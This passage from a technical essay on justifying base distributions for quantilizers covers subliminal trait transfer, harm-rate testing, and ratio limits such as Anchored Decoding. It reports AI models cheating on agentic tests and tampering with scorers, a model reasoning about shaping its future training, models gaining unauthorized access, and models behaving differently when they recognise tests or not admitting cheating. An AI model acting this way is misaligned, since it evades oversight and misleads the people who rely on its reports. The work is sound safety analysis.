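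Whether a student inherits these traits seems to depend heavily on the fine-tuning method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving the model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines how complicated a change it can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company knows whether the GPT-4.1 results also depended on a low-rank method.

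Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show the trait only under the system prompt it had during training. The table gives the share of answers that mention wolves for students of a wolf-loving Qwen at rank 8. The first two prompts identify the model as Qwen or ChatGPT.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
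| Qwen | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| None | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

They conclude that the effect is a fragile, unstable way to transmit behavior. That is good news for developers worried about accidental transfer, but it makes testing harder. Someone who tested the student in the second row with Qwen's default prompt would see wolves in 0.9% of its answers and have no reason to expect 97.9% under another prompt.

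Whether a trait transfers may also depend more on the training recipe than on the model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, for instance, while Blank and colleagues did. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, either added extra tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none under the standard recipe.

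The traits are also very artificial. A typical prompt reads, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The student then learns only from about 10,000 number sequences. Real instruction data covers many subjects, and a real teacher's faults may be less uniform than an obsession. Nature Asia reports that the researchers call the traits simplistic and want more work on complex ones. The misaligned teacher is a better model of the danger, but there is much less evidence about such teachers than about those prompted to love animals.

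### Broad prompts and other model families

A trait can pass between unrelated models when the prompts are open-ended. In the LessWrong post *Subliminal learning across models*, a Gemma model answered ordinary questions while favoring a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Training on these answers, even after heavy filtering, made Qwen and OLMo students favor the target more. Sometimes the students came to favor something closely related to the target, such as Lenin instead of Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism.

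The researchers acknowledge that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the answers retain faint associations with the target. One commenter distinguishes associations that exist in the world, such as tweed with Britain, which any model can learn, from those that exist only inside one model, as in the number experiments. A good enough reader could in principle find the first kind. A strong model that knew to look for a hidden target guessed several targets from the data but failed on others, including Catholicism.

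Testing a student only for the teacher's known faults isn't enough, because students also acquire related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's preferences also shifted toward things similar to the teacher's favorite. This happened in several model families and with data as different as chemical symbols and Python code. If harmful tendencies cluster in the same way, a teacher that flatters its users could produce a student that also hides bad news from them. However, the experiments covered only preferences for things like cities, animals and colors.

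### What a better inspection can find

The hidden signal is easy to miss, but the starting model can pick it up. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, it did little better than chance (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Hu and colleagues instead asked which system prompt would make the data most probable under the model that generated it. For a system prompt s, the expected loss on the data is

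L(s) = H(T) + KL(T‖M_s),

where T is the teacher's distribution, H(T) is its entropy and M_s is the starting model with prompt s. The first term doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. In principle, then, the most predictive prompt reveals the trait. On the animal datasets, the average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the prompt that had generated the data.

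That prompt is hard to find. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 17 for an earlier method of the same kind. Six other search methods never identified it, and neither did GPT-5.4-mini when it was given examples and asked to propose prompts. SALVE also recovered traits from data that had no visible effect on the student.

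Another approach is to examine the student after training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the inherited trait from the weights of nearly every student they tried. They also connected students to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favorite animal more often. The weights revealed even traits that didn't show up in the images.

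So inspection can work, but only if it uses the model as well as the text. SALVE's theory assumes that the teacher's trait came from a prompt, but a fault that arose during reward training may have no short description. The developer also needs access to the right starting model. A list of inherited traits doesn't show how much harm they would do, so the developer has to test the finished student.

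### What an inherited tendency does to the bound

Suppose an assistant should stay neutral about politicians, so naming a favorite counts as harm. A 0.1-quantilizer with the control student from the Trump experiment as its base names Trump in at most 0.6% of answers. With the other student as its base, the bound exceeds 100%, and even plain imitation (q = 1) names him 78% of the time.

If an inherited tendency raises the base's harm rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, the upper limit on the quantilizer's harm rate is 2% at q = 0.5 and 10% at q = 0.1. A larger q lowers this limit, but never below the base's own 1%. If the score favors the tendency, harmful responses become more common than in the base, and at q = 0.01 every response can be harmful.

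The composition rule from repeated selection doesn't account for this. A lineage with no selection has a total factor of 1, but its harm rate can still be 10,000 times that of the data. The rule compares responses to the same prompt, and a dataset of number sequences contains no responses to questions about politics. The rule would still hold if the developer started from the teacher's harm rate on those questions and the student copied the teacher exactly on them. To learn that rate, the developer has to question the teacher under the same prompt it had while writing the data.

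The risk depends on how the synthetic data was made. Self-Align trained LLaMA on its own prompted answers with the prompt removed, almost as in the owl experiment. This technique is called context distillation, and Hu and colleagues treat prompted subliminal learning as a special case of it. Sun and colleagues wanted to transfer good traits, but a student could pick up unwanted ones in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 also learned from a model that shared its starting point. Alpaca and DeepSeek's small Qwen and Llama students had teachers from other model families, so the model-specific signal probably didn't reach them, though broader associations could have. A developer that uses its own model as the teacher knows more about the lineage, but its student is more exposed to hidden transfer.

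### Teachers that consider their successors

A teacher can pass on traits without intending to, as the owl-loving models presumably did. But some models now reason about how their outputs will affect later training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, report examples from the language model GLM-5.3, which they noticed while reading transcripts of standard tests. The model occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and that a misaligned action now could make similar ones more likely later. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training or future models.

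In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so avoid being changed. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it, and want people to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

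Hidden inheritance of traits weakens one reason for trusting a quantilizer's base distribution. A human track record is informative partly because people weren't searching for ways to exploit the machine's score. Similarly, a teacher's samples are good evidence about its student only if the teacher didn't choose them for their effect on the student. Suppose a teacher slants one answer in 1,000 to influence the student, and a filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth of answers keeps all the slanted ones. They then make up 1% of the student's data. The filter can make these answers at most 10 times as common, but that cap doesn't limit what the student learns from them about other situations.

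If a teacher only pretends to be aligned, its answers are still good, so a student from another model family might learn from them safely. A student with the same starting point might also inherit the teacher's hidden goals. Cloud and colleagues single out this case because ordinary tests might miss the problem in the teacher too. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. However, nobody has shown GLM-5.3 putting a hidden signal into training data, and a model that can reason about training is still far from being able to steer it.

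Deliberate attempts to evade a screen are a concern even without such a teacher. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Human writing carries traits too

One reply is that human data has the same problem. People's prejudices and bad habits affect what they write about other subjects, and a model can learn them even if they are never stated. Nobody has inspected all the text behind a pretrained model. If hidden traits disqualify a synthetic base, they might seem to disqualify a human one too.

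Human text can carry hidden traits too, but people don't share the student's initial parameters, so they can't transmit traits through quirks of those parameters. Their traits can pass only through associations that exist in the world, which other readers and models have some chance of noticing. A large body of human text also comes from many authors, whose peculiarities partly cancel out, whereas a single teacher has the same peculiarities in every example. And when the base distribution describes what people do, the human track record already includes the effects of their hidden traits.

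These advantages shrink once a model chooses which human text to keep. Hu and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, and selected subsets of pairs that agreed with a prompt describing a trait. Training on these subsets made models sycophantic or misaligned, even when a different model had selected the pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies this kind of selection to sources that include Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site with human-written posts, and for that site keeps only the top 5% of the pairs that agree with the trait. In those experiments, the selecting model was prompted to favor the trait. A developer who uses a model to rate human answers for quality gives it no such prompt, but the ratings could still select for any unnoticed preferences the model has.

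## When a machine-descended base can be justified

A developer who can't rely on human authorship, or on reading the training data, can still justify a base distribution in two ways. The developer can measure how often the finished model does harm, or can limit how much more likely the model makes any output than a human-derived ancestor does. With that limit, the human track record still provides some evidence about the model's safety.

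### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a company wants a 0.01-quantilizer to do harm at most once in 10,000 answers. The quantilizer's harm rate can be up to 100 times the base's, so the base's rate has to stay below one in a million. To check this, the company can draw independent responses from the base to typical requests and look for harm. By the rule of 3, it needs about three million clean responses for 95% confidence. If one response is harmful, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

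It could also test the quantilizer directly. Showing a harm rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers. If the quantilizer draws 100 candidates for each answer, the test again takes three million draws from the base, but someone has to judge only 30,000 of them. The drawback is that the result holds only for the score used in the test, whereas a base with a harm rate below one in a million meets the target at q = 0.01 with any score.

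A large developer can easily generate three million responses, but making them independent is harder. If the developer draws 3,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, it learns a lot about those prompts but little about others. If 0.3% of all prompts always led to harm, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would include none of them 5% of the time. So the overall harm rate could be 0.3% even if no sampled response was harmful, which makes the bound at q = 0.01 no better than 30%.

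Real failures do cluster this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A search through about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation. For failures like these, the number of different setups in the sample matters more than the number of transcripts.

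A clean sample also bounds only how often harm occurs and gives little information about how severe it would be. After three million clean trials, each new trial could still have a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which could make the base's expected harm very high.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

Most safety tests draw one or a few responses per prompt, which can be badly misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

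| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | At least one of 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A quantilizer that draws 100 candidates per answer draws 10,000 candidates over 100 answers. If its base were Llama-3.1-8B, its score favored harmful answers, and users made each of these requests 100 times, it would probably give at least one harmful answer to about three quarters of the requests.

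Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a steering vector to the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, which gives harmful answers much more often. Then they correct for the change. If γ(y) is the original model's probability for response y, V(y) is the unsafe version's, and c(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate is the average of

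c(y)·γ(y)/V(y)

over responses from the unsafe version. A harmful response that has a probability of 1% under the unsafe version and one in a million under the original counts as only 0.0001 of a harmful response. With 500 samples, the method can estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The reduction in samples depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harm as the original. Suppose the original gives dangerous advice once in a million responses and leaks private data once in 100,000. If steering raises the first rate to 10% and leaves the second unchanged, 500 samples will contain about 50 cases of dangerous advice and almost certainly no leaks. The estimated rate of harm will be about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 times that. Importance sampling is therefore a poor way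 to rule out harms the developer doesn't already know about, though it measures known ones well.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a developer can't treat one wording as representative of a topic. They used extreme value statistics to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests from the distribution of rates on tested ones. This had some success, but the predictions are again only estimates.

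### Proving that a base is unsafe

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, wanted limits that are certain to hold. Their method treats a model's possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and searches it for harmful text:

1. The model supplies the exact probability of each partial response.
2. If a partial response is already harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, so its whole probability belongs to the harm rate.
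3. The sum of these probabilities over all the harmful partial responses found so far is a lower bound on the harm rate.

The search favors probable branches where the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the lower bound is still correct.

For a question about the best ways to rob a bank, the search proved that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful answer at least 1.34 times in a million at temperature 0.4. The company's quantilizer can tolerate only one in a million, so the model fails the standard on this prompt. The search used only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and could show only that the rate was below about 10%.

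A lower bound can disqualify a base but can't approve one. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. After n trials with no harm, its upper end is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of error. At α = 0.05, a limit of one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean trials. This is more than three million because the interval reserves half of the 5% for errors at its lower end, which a developer who needs only an upper limit can ignore.

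In principle, the tree could also give an upper limit on the probability of a harmful response, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the search would have to find harmless responses that make up 99.9999% of the model's output probability. This is infeasible for open-ended text but easy for a base that chooses among a few hundred fixed replies.

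Even a proven bound depends on the definition of harm. In several of the experiments, a response was harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. That definition also included answers that gave general information along with warnings.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

Current models do harm at a rate far higher than one in a million on tests that give them a chance to cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross.

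The table treats each model as the base of a quantilizer that selects among whole runs. A student that copied one of these models perfectly would have the same limits.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41% | vacuous |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% | vacuous |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | vacuous | vacuous |
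| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | vacuous | vacuous |

The bound is vacuous wherever q is no larger than the cheating rate. For Grok 4.7, that rate is 0.509, so the quantilizer would have to keep more than half of the base distribution to get any guarantee. The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same measured rate as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. At q = 0.1, its bound could be anywhere from 12% to 78%, and at q = 0.01 the bound is vacuous across the whole interval.

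The quantilizer's actual cheating rate might well reach these limits, because cheating usually raises the score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. If the score is the amount of space freed, that run ranks near the top.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote these scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, though the company describes the work in them as ordinary tasks. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what users ask for, so their averages don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday use. If only one real task in 200 offered a comparable opportunity, and GPT-6.2 Astra never cheated on the rest, its overall rate would be 0.004% and the limit at q = 0.01 would be 0.4%. The limit would still be 80% on the tasks that did offer the opportunity.

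A second set of tests gives similar results. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. At q = 0.1, the upper limit on the quantilizer's cheating rate is 91% for the Claude model and over 100%, and therefore vacuous, for the other three. Even if a model never cheated in 475 runs, the upper limit on its own cheating rate would be about 0.63%, which rises to 63% after quantilizing at q = 0.01.

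### Harms that tests miss

Finding no harm in three million trials is informative only to the extent that the judge can detect harm. If the judge catches a tenth of harmful responses, this result shows only that the harm rate is below about one in 100,000, and the upper limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's harm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of harm, no number of trials can limit the estimate of how often it occurs.

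Asking the model doesn't solve this. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks and uses a program to detect their use, so it doesn't rely on human or model judges. This makes the count reliable for planted exploits, though a model may also find others.

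The human track record also covers harms that nobody listed. A machine base can build a similar record if a company uses it for years in a limited role and tracks what happens to customers. But developers replace models every few months, and a student can differ from its teacher through copying errors and inherited traits, so the record has to start again with each model. A pessimistic imitator, which asks its teacher whenever it is unsure, might carry a record from one model to the next.

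### Models that recognize a test

Test results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. If a model never does harm when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes every test, the trials provide no evidence about real use. If it recognizes 99% of tests, only 30,000 of three million clean trials provide any evidence, and the model's harm rate in real use could be as high as one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer using this model as its base could then do harm up to 1% of the time, a hundred times the company's target.

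It can be very hard to tell whether this is happening. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. A developer can use the lower rate in the cost bound if the improvement came from training, but if it came from awareness, the rate in real use may not have changed.

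Anthropic addresses the general problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely in its models and that misalignment confined to particular situations has low expected harm. It acknowledges that the models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that this second kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

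METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

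The review was fairly light, and METR's researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it redacted nothing. The review's main conclusion still matters for quantilizers. A model may have a low harm rate because it usually fails at harmful plans that need a lot of skill. A quantilizer picks the highest-scoring outputs, which are often those where the model performed unusually well, so limited ability protects less after selection than before it. The next model generation may also lack the same limits.

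### Checking outputs against the ancestor

The second way to justify a base requires no list of harms. It limits how much more likely a response can be under the base than under a human-derived ancestor, using the same cap that can hold a student close to its teacher. If a response y has probability S(y) under the base and H(y) under the ancestor, and S(y)/H(y) exceeds a budget R, the system declines often enough to lower the response's probability to R·H(y). As long as declining is harmless, a q-quantilizer on the capped base has an expected cost of at most R/q times the ancestor's.

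The check can catch an inherited trait that nobody thought to test for. For example, the student of the pro-Trump teacher named Trump as its favorite politician in 78% of answers. If the ancestor did so in 0.06%, a budget of R = 100 would limit the student to at most 6%. The check also runs on every answer in real use, so a model can't get around it by behaving well only in tests.

However, the ancestor has to be even safer than a tested base. If h is the ancestor's harm rate and r the acceptable rate for the quantilizer, the budget has to satisfy

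R ≤ r·q/h.

For the company that accepts one harm in 10,000 at q = 0.01, a budget of R = 100 requires an ancestor that does harm at most once in 100 million responses. Confirming that by testing would take about 300 million trials without harm. It would be better to test the base itself, which would take only three million. So relying on the ancestor makes sense only if other evidence shows that it rarely does harm.

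The human track record might justify assuming that outlandish harms occur less than once in 100 million responses. It doesn't justify this for familiar harms such as insults and scams, which a model fitted to web text will produce far more often.

The guarantee depends only on the ratio, so the reference model doesn't have to be an ancestor of the base. Any model with the same set of possible outputs works if the developer has good reason to trust it and can compute its probabilities.

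### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical system that works this way, applied to copyright. Language models sometimes repeat long passages from books in their training data. The system combines a strong "risky" model, which may have memorized such passages, with a weak "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In one pair, the risky model is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the safe one is TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves.

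For each token, the system looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two,

p(t) ∝ p_safe(t)^w · p_risky(t)^(1 − w),

where w is just large enough to meet the budget. Because KL divergences add up along a sequence, limiting each token also limits the whole response.

To make better use of the budget, the system carries any unused part over to later tokens when the two models' predictions are similar. It also starts with a smaller budget when the prompt is much more predictable under the risky model than under the safe one, as the opening line of a famous novel would be. The smaller starting budget helps because copying tends to begin early in a response.

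The researchers compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. For the Llama and TinyComma pair, 53% of the claims in the system's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone, and its fluency score was 4.0 out of 5, compared with the safe model's 3.0. Generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. A variant that works on bytes instead of tokens handles pairs of models that divide text into tokens differently.

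The main version limits KL divergence, but He and colleagues also tested one that limits the largest probability ratio. It produced more fluent text for a given reduction in copying, but the text was less factually accurate. The two limits give a quantilizer very different guarantees. Suppose the safe model does something harmful once in a trillion responses. A KL budget of 20 nats would allow the combined system to do it up to 74% of the time. If the same budget applied to the logarithm of the largest ratio, the rate could be at most e²⁰ times one in a trillion, or about 0.05%.

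In the experiments with whole tokens, the budgets for a 200-token response ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. If the safe model causes a harm once in a million responses, even the 20-nat budget doesn't rule out that harm in every response, whichever divergence the budget limits, because e²⁰ is about 485 million.

### Why origin settles copying but not harm

Budgets this large can still prevent copying because a model that has never seen a long passage gives it a very low probability. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of about 5%, so the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰. A ratio budget of 20 nats can multiply that by at most 485 million, to about 10⁻²⁵², which rules out copying for all practical purposes. A KL budget of 20 nats limits the chance of copying to about 3.4%. At 600 nats or more, which covers the larger settings in the experiments,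 the KL bound no longer excludes copying, and the evidence comes from the measured results.

The source of the training data therefore almost entirely determines whether a model can copy a text. If the data contains neither a novel nor long quotations from it, the model can't reproduce a page of it except by an extremely unlikely coincidence. A developer can establish this from licenses and records, without judging the novel or testing the model.

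Harmful behavior differs from particular texts because it can be worded in countless ways. Each wording of dangerous medical advice may be extremely improbable, but together they may make up one answer in a thousand. The ratio bound applies to the whole set, so the combined system gives such advice at most R times as often as the safe model. But the license of the training data doesn't determine how often the safe model gives it, since public-domain texts can contain dangerous advice too, such as the many nineteenth-century medical books that recommend mercury.

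A model can also work out harmful actions that no document describes. With ordinary programming skill, it can write code that recognizes a company's tests and returns the expected outputs, even if it has never read about the test suite. It can learn that skill from openly licensed code as well as from any other code.

He and colleagues suggest applying their method wherever a strong model has to stay close to a trusted one, including for safety restrictions. The mathematics carries over, but in the copyright case the safe model is trusted because of where its data came from. A developer who wants to prevent harm in general needs a different reason to trust the model.

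### What the limit costs

A ratio limit applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. If the ancestor solves a problem once in a million attempts, then with R = 100 and q = 0.01 the quantilizer solves it at most 1% of the time, however good the base has become at it. The same 1% limit applies to a harm equally rare under the ancestor. The check can't be used to separate breakthroughs from disasters, because the ancestor would almost never produce either.

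Long text makes this worse because small differences in wording add up. A budget of R = 100 is 4.6 nats, or 0.023 nats per token over 200 tokens. The strictest setting in the Anchored Decoding experiments was 0.1 nats per token. With less than a quarter of that, the combined system would probably write much like the safe model, which got 91% of its biographical claims wrong. A system that rejects responses above the budget would probably reject almost all of them, because the exact wording of two models so rarely matches.

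The correction is much easier if the system chooses from a short list of actions and the developer compares the probabilities of actions instead of wordings. An assistant that handles complaints might have five options, one of which is to delete them. If the ancestor would do this 1% of the time and the base 25% of the time, setting R = 2 caps the base's probability of deletion at 2%. The ordinary actions may need no correction. For very rare actions, the developer still needs many samples to estimate the ancestor's rate, since many different texts can lead to the same action.

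### Ancestors trained on AI-written text

Ancestors trained only on human-written text are also becoming harder to find, as DeepSeek's pretraining data showed. Suppose 99% of an ancestor's training text is human-written, with a harm rate of one in 100 million, and 1% is machine-written, with a rate of one in 100,000. The overall harm rate is then about 11 in 100 million, so the budget R has to be about 11 times smaller than for a purely human ancestor.

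The average share of machine-written text in an ancestor's training data may also understate the problem. The ratio check compares probabilities for a given prompt, and a quantilizer's prompts often look like requests to an AI assistant. On the web, the text that follows such a request was often written by an AI assistant. An ancestor whose training data is only 1% machine-written might therefore respond to these prompts largely by imitating optimized models, and the check would measure the base's distance from those models instead of from people.

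A developer could use an ancestor trained only on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made machine-written text common. Such a model lacks information about later events and is less capable than a new one, so staying within a given budget sacrifices more usefulness. Openly licensed text isn't a substitute, since a license doesn't establish that a person wrote it. Mixing in real human data can stabilize repeated selection, but developers again have to know which data is human.

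### What each route proves

The two routes give different guarantees and depend on different evidence.

| | Measured harm rate | Ratio limit against an ancestor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee for a quantilizer | Harm rate at most p/q, with a stated confidence | Expected cost at most R/q times the ancestor's |
| Harms covered | Those the judge recognizes | All, including unlisted ones |
| Evidence needed | Millions of independent trials on realistic prompts | A reason to think the ancestor's expected cost is very low |
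| If the model recognizes tests | The measured rate may be too low | The guarantee still holds |
| Main cost | Testing each new model | Lost capability |

Testing is more practical than the ratio limit for a narrow task with recognizable harms, such as sorting invoices or answering questions about deliveries. The ratio limit is more attractive when nobody can list the worst harms, but a limit tight enough to give a useful guarantee will probably make the system nearly useless for long text. It works better for short answers and choices among a few actions.

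A developer can also combine them, using tests for familiar harms and the ratio limit for the rest. If p₁ is the tested limit on familiar harms and h₂ the ancestor's rate of all others, the quantilizer's harm rate is at most

(p₁ + R·h₂)/q.

To keep the risk of harm within one in 10,000 at q = 0.01, the developer could allow the base a rate of one in two million for familiar harms and the same for unfamiliar ones. With R = 100, the ancestor's rate of unfamiliar harms would have to be below one in 200 million, and the tests would take about six million clean trials instead of three million. The ancestor may still produce familiar harms quite often, since the tests on the base cover those.

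Raising q is often the easiest improvement. At q = 0.1, the base can have a harm rate of one in 100,000 and still meet the same target, so verifying it by testing alone takes about 300,000 clean trials. The quantilizer then chooses from the top tenth of the base instead of the top hundredth, but for many tasks the loss in quality may be small compared with the effort of running another 2.7 million trials.
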